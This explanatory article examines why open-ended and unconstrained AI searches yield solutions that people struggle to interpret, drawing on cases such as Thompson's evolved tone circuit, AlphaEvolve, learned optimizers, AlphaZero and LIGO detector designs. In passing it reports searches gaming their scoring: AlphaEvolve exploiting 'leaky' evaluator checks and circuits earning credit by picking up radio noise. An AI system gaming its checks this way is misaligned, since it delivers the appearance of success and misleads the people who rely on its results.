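# Why Open-Ended AI Systems Produce Solutions People Cannot Readily Interpret, and Why That Makes Them Hard to Diagnose

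## What is an open-ended system, and when is its product uninterpretable?

An open-ended system keeps producing new things indefinitely, such as programs, pictures, game strategies or organisms. The idea comes from biological evolution, which researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software, tried early on to reproduce on computers. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase "open-ended evolution" to a 1991 paper. Machine-learning researchers have since applied the idea to systems that need not evolve in Darwin's sense.

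Open-ended AI systems often produce solutions that work, or at least score well, though nobody can say how. Two terms need clarifying before we can ask why. "Open-ended" has several competing definitions, one of which rules out incomprehensible products, and "uninterpretable" covers at least three kinds of ignorance.

### Variation, selection and archives

Most of these systems run the same loop, and no one has to design or understand what it produces. The system makes slightly changed copies of something it already has (variation). A score, a person's choice or survival then determines which copies will have descendants (selection). The system also stores what it has made in an archive, so that later rounds can start from there. A product's lineage is its chain of ancestors.

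Tierra, a simulated world from 1991, is about the simplest example of an open-ended system. It consists of small programs that copy themselves inside a shared computer memory. A person wrote the first program, and after that nobody scored the programs. Those that got copied persisted. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) recount in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the descendants evolved arms races between parasites and the parasites of those parasites.

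*Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website that shows a visitor 15 images. The visitor picks the ones they like, and the software mates and mutates those to make the next 15. A small network of mathematical functions generates each image. It takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Sine functions produce repetition, and bell curves produce symmetry. The networks start small, and the algorithm adds functions and connections over the generations, so the images can become more intricate.

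One person tires after 10 or 20 generations of breeding images. Picbreeder let visitors publish an image so that strangers could continue breeding from it, which allowed a lineage to run for hundreds of generations. One landscape took its first breeder 40 generations from scratch, but branching from it to a different landscape took only 14. By 2011 users had published over 7,000 images. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes most of what the networks can draw as "uninterpretable blobs", yet people found faces, insects and skulls without anyone having set a target.

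Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to vary programs (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025). A person supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that scores any candidate with one or more numbers. The system then builds a prompt from a parent program in its database and a few others included as examples. The language model proposes edits, the system applies them, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting program. Promising programs go back into the database, which serves as the archive. In one case, this loop rewrote a search program over 15 mutations until it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, had stood for 56 years.

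### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition of an open-ended system that machine-learning researchers now cite most readily. Under this definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer exactly when that observer finds its successive artifacts novel and can also learn from them. An artifact is anything the system makes and keeps, and the observer may be a person or a model.

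In symbols, the system produces artifacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in order. After watching the first $t$ of them, the observer has a statistical model $\hat{X}_t$ that predicts later ones. A loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how badly the model formed at time $t$ predicts the artifact that arrives at time $T$. Novelty means that

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

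Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, choose any future artifact, and a still less predictable one lies further ahead. Learnability means that

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Here the artifact at time $T$ stays fixed, and the more of the history an observer has seen, the better they predict it. Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as an informal example of a system that meets both conditions. A student at another lab finds its papers increasingly surprising, but reading the earlier ones helps with the later ones.

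Two noisy televisions show what each condition is for. Imagine a set that shows only static, every pixel at a random brightness. An observer can learn this set, because after enough frames their model matches the distribution. What remains is pure chance, which no amount of watching will remove. Suppose each pixel is black or white with equal probability and the loss counts bits. A perfect model then loses one bit per pixel on the next frame, and one bit per pixel on a frame ten years from now. No later frame is harder than an earlier one, so novelty fails. (Hughes and colleagues put the loss of novelty at the point where the model has converged. Read literally, the inequality fails sooner, since even a half-trained model that makes the same forecast for every future frame will do equally badly on all of them.)

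Now suppose someone with a remote control occasionally switches the television to a channel with an arbitrary distribution, unrelated to that of any earlier channel. Each switch may surprise the observer again. But an observer who has seen 500 channels can predict the next one no better than an observer who has seen five. The loss therefore does not fall as the history lengthens, and this time the system is not learnable.

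Hughes and colleagues leave the word "interesting" out of their definition and use the loss instead, so the interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer has chosen to predict. The observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system.

### A result that follows from the definition

If a system is open-ended only when observers can learn from its products, then a system whose products nobody can learn from is not open-ended for people, however inventive it may be. Hughes and colleagues accept this. They imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but can learn nothing from them. An engineering student finds them novel and learns from them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight follows them easily and is never surprised. The machine is open-ended only for the student. Similarly, at some point an average Go player can no longer improve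 by studying the games of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero is then no longer open-ended for that player, though perhaps it still is for a professional.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), who adopt this definition in *Position* to discuss safety, note that it excludes systems whose output is unintelligible. The complaint that open-ended systems produce things people cannot understand therefore sounds close to a contradiction. This is partly a matter of labelling, because a system that its observers can no longer understand keeps running even though it no longer counts as open-ended. Hughes and colleagues themselves treat that moment as a danger, because overseers can no longer give informed guidance.

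Other definitions do not have this result. There are many, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still finds no full consensus. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues sort open-ended evolution in artificial life into kinds, such as the ongoing generation of interesting new entities or of major transitions. A system can qualify without anyone having to learn anything. They concede that "interesting" is vague and subjective, but show why they cannot simply drop it by citing a very simple model that generates new entities forever, all statistically much alike.

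Some definitions do not require an observer. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016) calls a finite system unbounded if it does not repeat itself within the time such a system would normally take to return to an earlier state. It also requires behaviour that the system would never show in isolation. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) nearly reverses the learnability condition. It defines open-endedness by the growth of complexity and proves that strongly open-ended systems must be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can determine in advance what they will do.

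Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, have a different objection, which is that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting any better at anything. They look instead at how much an agent must know about its environment to earn a given average reward, and call an environment open-ended if some agent can make that quantity grow in proportion to time. A choice among eight buttons fails, because three bits are enough to say which button is best and further knowledge earns nothing. Whether a human being could follow what the agent learns does not enter into it. (Whether one can define structure without reference to an observer is a dispute of its own.)

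### Open-ended, or only unconstrained?

In practice, people use "open-ended" more loosely than any of these definitions allow. For example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The system starts from a single agent and keeps an archive of every descendant that can still edit code. Any agent in the archive may become a parent, including mediocre ones, and the paper's subtitle calls this open-ended evolution. Success on SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, rose from 20% to 50%, which is a strong result. The archive contributed to it, since a version that always built on its latest self did worse. But the experiment does not establish that novelty and learnability would continue without end, because it ran for 80 iterations and scored each agent on fixed sets of tasks.

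AlphaEvolve is even further from the strict sense of "open-ended". Novikov and colleagues explain that the human defines the "what" and the system works out the "how". A better name for this is unconstrained search, because the goal is fixed and the evaluator scores only what a candidate does, regardless of how it is built. The same kind of search produced a circuit, evolved on a real chip, that could tell two tones apart.

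Strict open-endedness and unconstrained search overlap, but the first is a property of a sequence of products in relation to an observer, and the second is a property of the scoring rule. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, had a fixed goal, to win at Go. Hughes and colleagues still give it as their first example of an open-ended system, because its successive strategies kept surprising experts who could learn from them. Their other examples are open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, begins to run out of novelty after about a month of training, and POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with agents to run them, will plateau once the agents can cross every course the software can represent.

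Much of the evidence on opaque artifacts comes from unconstrained searches with fixed goals. It applies to open-ended systems to the extent that their products are opaque for the same reason, which is that artifacts are selected for how they behave, regardless of how they are built. It is much weaker evidence about anything that depends on the search continuing indefinitely.

### Three things a person may lack

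Someone who calls an artifact uninterpretable may be unable to predict what it will do, unable to explain how it works, or unable to explain why the search produced it. A person can have one of these problems without the others.

Learnability measures only one of the three, prediction, and only for the features in the loss. Go players raised their win rate against AlphaGo by studying its play, and the inequality did not require them to know which computations inside the network had picked a move. For safety, Hughes and colleagues also ask that observers "at least partially understand the significance" of new artifacts, but their formula ensures this only if the observer has chosen a loss that penalises wrong guesses about significance. A system can therefore be open-ended in the strict sense and still produce artifacts that nobody can explain, which mostly resolves the near-contradiction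 noted earlier.

Interpreting a program usually means explaining how it works. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes running AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, mostly in what it calls search mode. In this mode, each evolved program searches for a mathematical object within a time limit, starting from the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. Several specialised programs often produce the final object in succession. The paper reports that these programs "can not easily be interpreted", while the objects can be studied like any others, and one of them led to a further paper by Terence Tao, a co-author of the study. The opacity did little harm here because a mathematician can check the object and discard the program. When people intend to use the evolved program itself, they have no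 separate object to check instead.

Even when every line of the result is readable, it may still be unclear why the search produced it. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that a system like AlphaEvolve could have reached a high score by finding a new algorithm, retuning the constants of an old one, recombining ideas already in the language model, or overfitting to the evaluator. To tell these apart, they collected the full records of 121 runs, including every program, prompt, score and parent, and wrote software that can return to a point in a run, change one thing and run it again.

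The site Picbreeder keeps every image in every published line of descent, so a picture's ancestry is known, but the record doesn't show why a succession of strangers preferred one image to another. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017) notes that the users behind a long lineage may all have had different strategies and motives. Their choices also can't be explained by assuming that the final picture was the goal all along. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports a test in which Woolley and Stanley gave Picbreeder's own algorithm two of its users' discoveries, the Skull and the Butterfly, as explicit targets, and the algorithm could not find them again.

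Diagnosis means identifying the part, event or condition that caused a behaviour, well enough to predict or repair it. Prediction alone is not enough, because someone who has noticed that a program fails on large inputs can avoid them without knowing what to fix. Diagnosis needs some account of the mechanism, though usually a local one, since an engineer can replace a faulty component without a theory of the whole machine. The engineer can then test that account by prediction. If they have found the right part, they should be able to say what will change when they disable it.

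People need the history of the search when the cause of a problem lies outside the artifact. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited "leaky" checks, for example when the evaluator tested a condition only at certain points though it should have held everywhere. Someone who examined such a program might find and delete the lines that take advantage of the untested points, but the evaluator would still have the same flaw, and the next run could find it again.

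## What happens when people take a discovered solution apart?

When people take a discovered solution apart, they can usually explain some of it, but its size is a poor guide to how much. Two engineers never fully explained a circuit of 32 logic cells, while physicists worked out the principles behind several detector designs that came from a template with hundreds of adjustable parameters.

These solutions, and the others below, all came from unconstrained searches with a fixed goal. (AlphaZero is the awkward case, since Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for players who can still learn from it.)

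### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes a search that tested every candidate circuit on a real chip rather than in simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of cells that a computer can rewire repeatedly by writing new bits into the chip's memory. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of the signals from its four neighbours or pass a neighbour's signal straight through. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of a chip with 64 × 64 cells. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so a string of 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

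The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is trivial for an engineer who can time the input against a clock or a resistor and capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. Many people thought the task impossible because a signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the two waves are about five orders of magnitude longer.

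The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation it copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents that it picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 random bit changes per string. To score a circuit, the equipment wrote its bits to the chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each frequency, and added up the output voltage over each burst. The score was

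$$\text{fitness} \propto \left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the voltage total for burst $t$, $S_1$ contains the 1 kHz bursts and $S_{10}$ the 10 kHz bursts. Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit which merely connected its input to its output would score zero. Any other difference in average output between the two tones earned credit, and either tone could be the high one. The formula has no term for how the circuit is built.

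Each test took five seconds, and the whole run took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation output a constant 5 volts regardless of its input, and it scored highest only because of measurement noise. By generation 220, the best circuit roughly copied its input. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 3,500 the output looked right, and the last stray spikes had disappeared by about generation 4,100. Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one.

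The absurd waveforms arose because Thompson's search did not require logic gates to settle. A logic gate is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally ends up fully high or fully low. Designers of digital circuits give every gate time to reach one of these states, partly by letting a signal loop back to affect its own source only at set moments, such as the tick of a clock. Thompson's search had no clock and did not enforce this rule, so a circuit could score well through anything its transistors did on the way between high and low.

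The circuit's performance depended on the particular silicon it had evolved on. It performed worse on a different but nominally identical chip. Even on another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, although a different member of the final population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Thompson also warmed the chip to 43 °C and cooled it to 23.5 °C. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched, far enough to make the output unsteady for one of the tones. Digital circuits usually behave the same across a range of temperatures and fail outside it. The timing therefore had to come from some physical property that varies with temperature, but resistance, capacitance and delay all vary with it, so the test could not identify which was responsible.

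### From 100 cells to 32

Thompson first traced the wiring. About half of the cells and wires had no path to the output, so on an ordinary chip they could not affect it.

To find out which cells actually mattered, Thompson wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its result to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the clamp in place and tried another, building up the largest set of cells that the circuit could do without. Researchers call this method ablation, which means disabling one part of a thing to see what changes. (In artificial life, where people do it to digital organisms, the word is knockout.)

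The program made mistakes in one corner of the array. Some cells there each lowered the score by less than the measurement noise when clamped, so the program left them clamped. The harm became noticeable only after several were clamped. Thompson settled these cases by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time to catch an occasional spike.

Thirty-two cells remained, and some had no path to the output. Clamping one of these cells badly degraded the circuit, even though no neighbour used the result it computed. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. In either case, the wiring diagram was accurate but left out something the circuit needed to work.

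### The search for the timing mechanism

Thompson then returned to the question with Paul Layzell, who was also evolving circuits at the University of Sussex. They first treated every cell as an ordinary logic gate, knowing that this might be wrong, and drew the circuit as a logic diagram with three parts, which they labelled A, B and C.

Parts A and B contained loops that the design rules forbid, but these loops did nothing whenever the circuit's input was high. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 if either of its inputs is 0, and a cascade of gates with this property broke every loop in the two parts. Within 20 nanoseconds of the circuit's input going high, A and B settled to fixed values until it went low again. Part C was a loop that held the output steady by feeding it back to itself.

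They next tried single pulses, which no circuit had received during evolution. After a 50-microsecond pulse, the length of the high half of one 10 kHz cycle, the output went high. After a 500-microsecond pulse, it went low. In both cases the output reached its new value within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. This was hard to believe because the circuit was responding to the pulse's length, yet according to the logic diagram almost nothing in it had changed during the pulse.

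Thompson and Layzell looked for hidden activity in several ways. Chips of this type draw more power when their internal voltages change, but power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an outside pin. This sometimes altered or destroyed the behaviour they wanted to observe, but they still observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit distinguished the pulses, and saw no activity during the pulse. In case very brief spikes were circulating unseen, they built a spike detector from two of the chip's cells, and it detected none.

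A computer simulation did no better at reproducing the behaviour. The researchers varied the delays and stray capacitances extensively, but the simulated circuit never performed the task, though it did confirm that the loops settle within tens of nanoseconds. They then rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, the same type of switch that makes up the cells, and matched the relative delays. The rebuilt circuit did not work either. These failures suggested that the original circuit relied on some property of its chip that was not captured by the logic or the delays they had modelled.

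Finally, they went back through the evolutionary record to the first ancestor that responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell's function ignored. Since the loops had not changed, circulating spikes now seemed even less likely to be the explanation.

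The ancestor helped Thompson and Layzell understand the final circuit, because part A of that circuit oscillated similarly. When a pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse lasted. Parts B and C convert the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation into a steady high or low output. The conversion relies on precise delays along the connections from A, and they understood it well enough to simulate it. The unconnected cells all lie on those connections or right beside them, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as clamping the cells.

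### An answer without the full mechanism

They never explained why part A starts differently after a long pulse than after a short one. Something on the chip must change slowly during the pulse while every logic value stays fixed. They ruled out circulating spikes, beats between two frequencies, gates that hover between their two states, and the chip's own heating. Their best guess was that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell later suggested only "possibly parasitic capacitance".

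An engineer deciding whether to use the circuit might care more about its reliability. A system with feedback can run normally for a long time and then abruptly behave differently without any outside disturbance. A search that tests each candidate for five seconds cannot detect this, and much longer tests would make the search impractical.

The logic analysis addressed this worry by showing that the input forces the circuit into the same fixed logical state every time it goes high, so a disturbance in the loops cannot build up from one cycle to the next. Thompson and Layzell could therefore conclude that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely, even though they were still missing a piece of the physics.

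However, this reassurance applies only to the circuit's logic. Some unidentified physical quantity, not a logic value, carries the timing, and the reset does not stop it from changing during a pulse. If that quantity drifted as the chip aged, the switching frequencies could drift too, as they did when Thompson heated the chip.

### Circuits that picked up radio

Layzell had built a board on which a search could connect real components by opening and closing electronic switches. In one experiment the search had to make ten transistors oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally supply the timing. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score based only on oscillation would have been the same for nearly all of these circuits, leaving the search no way to choose among them. Layzell therefore gave credit for a large output signal, even if it was just noise.

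Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. An oscilloscope showed that their output was a weak signal, 10 to 50 millivolts, whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits had apparently become radio receivers. They amplified radio waves from nearby PCs, using the copper tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Over the two milliseconds of a measurement, the waves were steady enough to earn a good score.

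This kind of receiver needs an input with extremely high resistance to current, and many of the circuits had one through a switch that the search had left open. The researchers could confirm this by bringing a hand close to the board, which raised the output voltage. This is an example of noise exploitation, in which a solution scores well through an accident of the test conditions, without the ability that the score should measure.

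Bird and Layzell could explain these failures better than the successes. When they replaced the transistors in a working oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. They simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected to find, and the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches on the board almost certainly played a part, but the researchers could probe only the connections to each switch, not the circuitry inside it.

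Some of the strangest dependencies were easy to test. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope. A simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which confirmed that current had been flowing to earth through the instrument. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Writing the circuit to the board again revived it whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in the original order, so the circuit probably depended on leftover charge. Thompson and Layzell had no similar way to turn off the timing effect in the tone circuit, because they did not know what it was.

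### Reading a trained optimizer

Software at least spares the analyst these physical complications. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and the standard ones are short formulas that people worked out from theory. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent neural networks to do the job instead. At step $k$ such a network receives the gradient $g^k$, which is the slope of the error with respect to one parameter $x$. The network also has an internal state $h$, and it updates both:

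$$h^{k+1}=F(h^k,g^k),\qquad x^{k+1}=x^k+w^{\top}h^{k+1}.$$

Training adjusted $F$ and the output weights $w$ to minimize the average error on a task, and the form of the rule was otherwise free. The researchers did this for four tasks, ranging from linear regression to training an image classifier with 82,250 parameters. On each task the learned optimizer had a lower average error than three standard optimizers, even though the researchers had tuned each of those by sampling 2,500 settings.

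To see what a network was doing, the researchers froze its state and plotted the change it made to the parameter against the gradient. Familiar techniques are easy to recognise on this plot. Plain gradient descent gives a straight line whose steepness is the learning rate. Gradient clipping, which limits the effect of very large gradients, flattens the line at both ends. Momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps, moves the whole line up or down.

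They also looked for fixed points, states at which the network would remain if the gradient stayed constant, so that $h^{*}\approx F(h^{*},g^{*})$. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost linearly, and its behaviour separates into independent components that each follow

$$v_j^{k+1}=\beta_j v_j^{k}+\alpha_j g+\text{const.}$$

This is the formula for momentum, where $\beta_j$ sets how much of the past a component retains and $\alpha_j$ is its learning rate. The trained optimizers did converge to fixed points, and in one optimizer a single component accounted for almost all of the momentum.

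Maheswaranathan and colleagues found momentum and a soft form of clipping in this way. In two of the optimizers, the state followed a set path even when the gradient was zero, and the learning rate changed along that path, which amounts to a built-in learning-rate schedule. Large gradients also pushed the state towards regions where the plotted line was shallower, so the optimizer took smaller steps. Established methods such as RMSProp have a similar effect, but the learned optimizers produce it by a mechanism that was new to the researchers.

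The explanation still has gaps. The optimizer for the image classifier used different learning rates for different layers, but the researchers stress that this finding is only a correlation, because the network could be responding to something else that varies with depth. They also say they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms fit together. Someone repairing one of these optimizers would have a good idea of where to look, but might not predict how a repair would affect the rest of it.

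### Teaching grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero taught itself chess as well as Go. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the chess version for ideas that people did not already have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, which they could write as a vector $v$. AlphaZero picks a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred in a given position, along with some inferior ones, and looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that would rank the preferred line higher at every step:

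$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T.$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity at step $t$ of the preferred line, $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same step of an inferior line, and $T$ is the length of the line. When a plan is meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. One version was stronger by 75 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess, so these positions were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned late.

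Most of the vectors were not useful, and many represented ideas that people already knew or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions for each vector, then tested whether it chose the final version's moves in examples it had not seen. This eliminated 97.6% of the vectors. The researchers also compared how well patterns from human games and patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct each remaining vector. They dropped 27.1% of these because they did not clearly belong to AlphaZero's games, which left fewer than 2% of the original vectors.

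The four grandmasters in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new ones. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its play and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one went only from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

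This evidence is encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept and acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. When they taught the older version of AlphaZero, they also trained it on random positions for comparison. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so it is unclear how much the grandmasters learned about the particular concepts.

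In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved the bishop back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The apparently wasted move made a queen sacrifice work a few moves later, because the advanced pawn left the opposing king exposed. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

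The grandmasters had only examples to learn from, without names or explanations for the concepts. Schut and colleagues could describe the concepts only loosely, and they concede that it is not obvious what the examples of a single concept have in common. The grandmasters got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, but that is far from knowing how the network chooses them.

### Detector designs that physicists could simplify

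The LIGO detectors in the United States find gravitational waves, which are ripples in space-time, by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and measuring tiny changes in the arms' lengths. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, used a search program called Urania to look for more sensitive detector layouts in simulation.

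Urania works on a template made of a grid of cells, each containing a beam splitter or a similar device with mirrors around it. Making a mirror perfectly transparent effectively removes it, so the program can change one layout into another by smoothly adjusting numbers. A 3 × 3 grid has up to 187 of these numbers, and a 5 × 5 grid has up to 463. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the researchers had about 50 designs that were more sensitive than LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors. They had first re-tuned Voyager for the same range of frequencies, so the improvement had to come from the new layouts and not just from better settings.

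"The outputs that the thing was giving us were really not comprehensible by people," Rana Adhikari said of the raw designs in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. The researchers simplified them with a method much like Thompson's clamping. They set each mirror to its most or least transparent, one at a time, and left it there if the sensitivity barely changed. They did the same with the spaces between components. This usually removed most of the lasers. They then made further replacements by hand, such as substituting a single mirror for several that only shifted the phase of the light. For one design, they accepted half the original sensitivity in exchange for a simpler layout.

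Krenn and colleagues could then explain three of the designs in physical terms. One of them, for detecting supernovae, contains a short cavity with 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the laser to push noticeably. The researchers suspected that this push was amplifying the signal. They tested this in simulation by giving every mirror infinite mass, so that the laser could no longer move it. They found that the push amplified the signal about a thousandfold and the noise only slightly.

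According to Quanta Magazine, the team needed months to work out the purpose of an extra three-kilometre ring in one design. The design probably relies on a way of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events* reports that developing and running the algorithms took about two years and that many of the tricks in the designs are "still completely alien" to the researchers.

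The explanations also apply to simulated detectors, which nobody has built. Krenn and colleagues calculated unacceptably high thermal noise in their simplified designs with very short cavities, and had to optimise those designs again with a minimum cavity length of 5 metres instead of 10 centimetres. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists other effects still missing from the model, including the thermal motion of the mirrors' suspensions and the noise from keeping the mirrors aligned.

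A smaller design by Krenn's group has been tested in the laboratory. Quanta Magazine describes an optical experiment, also found by computer, for entangling two particles of light that have never interacted. It looked so unlike the standard arrangement that Krenn was sure it was wrong. The design turned out to use an idea from another area of optics, and a separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024, a team in China reported that the experiment had worked.

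### Why some cases were easier

The most obvious difference is that the researchers who studied the optimizers and the detectors could read every quantity that affected the result and change each one without disturbing the others. Making the mirrors infinitely heavy, for example, is possible only in a simulation. Thompson and Layzell could clamp any cell, but the effect they were looking for was in the silicon, every probe risked disturbing it, and their copies of the circuit did not reproduce it.

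Access was not enough to explain AlphaZero, though. Schut and colleagues could read all of the network's activity and still struggled to put its concepts into words, because chess players had no terms for them. The optimizers were easier to explain because people had already invented momentum and gradient clipping and knew what each looks like on a plot. Likewise, the physicists could draw on established theory about how light moves mirrors. In the tone circuit, Thompson and Layzell explained only the parts that ordinary logic and known delays could describe.

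The comparison is somewhat unfair because the researchers in the easier cases had more choice about what to explain. Krenn and colleagues described three designs out of about 50, and Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of their candidate concepts before a grandmaster saw any. Thompson and Layzell had a single circuit, which they chose because it was so strange.

Asking a narrower question also helps. Thompson and Layzell could say whether the circuit was likely to misbehave in the long run because that depended on its logic, which they could observe and had a theory for. They would have needed to understand more of its physics to predict how it would perform on another chip.

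## Why does unconstrained search favour solutions people cannot follow?

A search that scores only behaviour gives readable solutions no advantage, and unreadable ones usually far outnumber them. This is probably the most general reason why the circuits and programs described above were so hard to analyse. Other reasons are that useless code piles up, parts come to depend on each other's quirks, some systems reward unfamiliarity directly, and some computations may have no short explanation. A strong counterargument is that evolution tends to produce simple outcomes.

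Most of the evidence again comes from unconstrained searches with a fixed goal. The main exception is Tierra, the simulated world of self-copying programs, where the results partly support the opposite conclusion.

### Millions of programs for one behaviour

Suppose a program has ten slots, each holding one instruction. Four particular instructions, in a fixed order, do the job. Each of the other six slots can hold any of five harmless instructions. There are 210 ways to place the four working instructions and $5^6 = 15{,}625$ ways to fill the remaining slots, so the number of programs that do exactly the same thing is

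$$\binom{10}{4}\times 5^6 = 210 \times 15{,}625 = 3{,}281{,}250.$$

A score based on behaviour is the same for all these programs. A person would prefer to read one with the four working instructions next to each other, but only seven of the 210 placements are like that. A program picked at random from the 3,281,250 therefore has about a 3% chance of being arranged that way.

Wolfram (2024), in *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, measured this sort of redundancy in cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row of coloured cells. At each step, every cell takes a new colour based on its own and its neighbours' colours, and the successive rows form a picture. With three colours and one neighbour on each side, the rule is a table of 27 entries. One entry must keep blank space blank, which leaves 26 that can vary.

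Each pattern started from a single coloured cell. The score was the number of steps before the pattern died out, and a pattern that never died scored zero. Wolfram began with a rule that killed everything immediately, changed one entry at a time at random, and kept any change that did not shorten the pattern's life or make it infinite. Different runs reached lifetimes of 107, 162 and 723 steps.

One of the evolved patterns used only 18 of the 26 entries in its rule. The other eight could each specify any of the three colours, so $3^8 = 6{,}561$ different rules draw the same picture. Wolfram also checked all 524,288 symmetric rules in a family with two colours and wider neighbourhoods. Of these, 77,624 produced patterns that eventually died out, but only 77 of the patterns were distinct, so each came from about a thousand rules on average.

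The redundancy helped the search. When Wolfram accepted only single changes that lengthened the pattern's life, the three-colour search got stuck after one step and the two-colour search could not start. Changes with no visible effect had to accumulate before one more change could make a difference. In one run, the search made 169 changes to reach a pattern it could have reached in nine, because many of the changes cancelled each other out. Most steps in a complete record of such a lineage are therefore no help in explaining the result.

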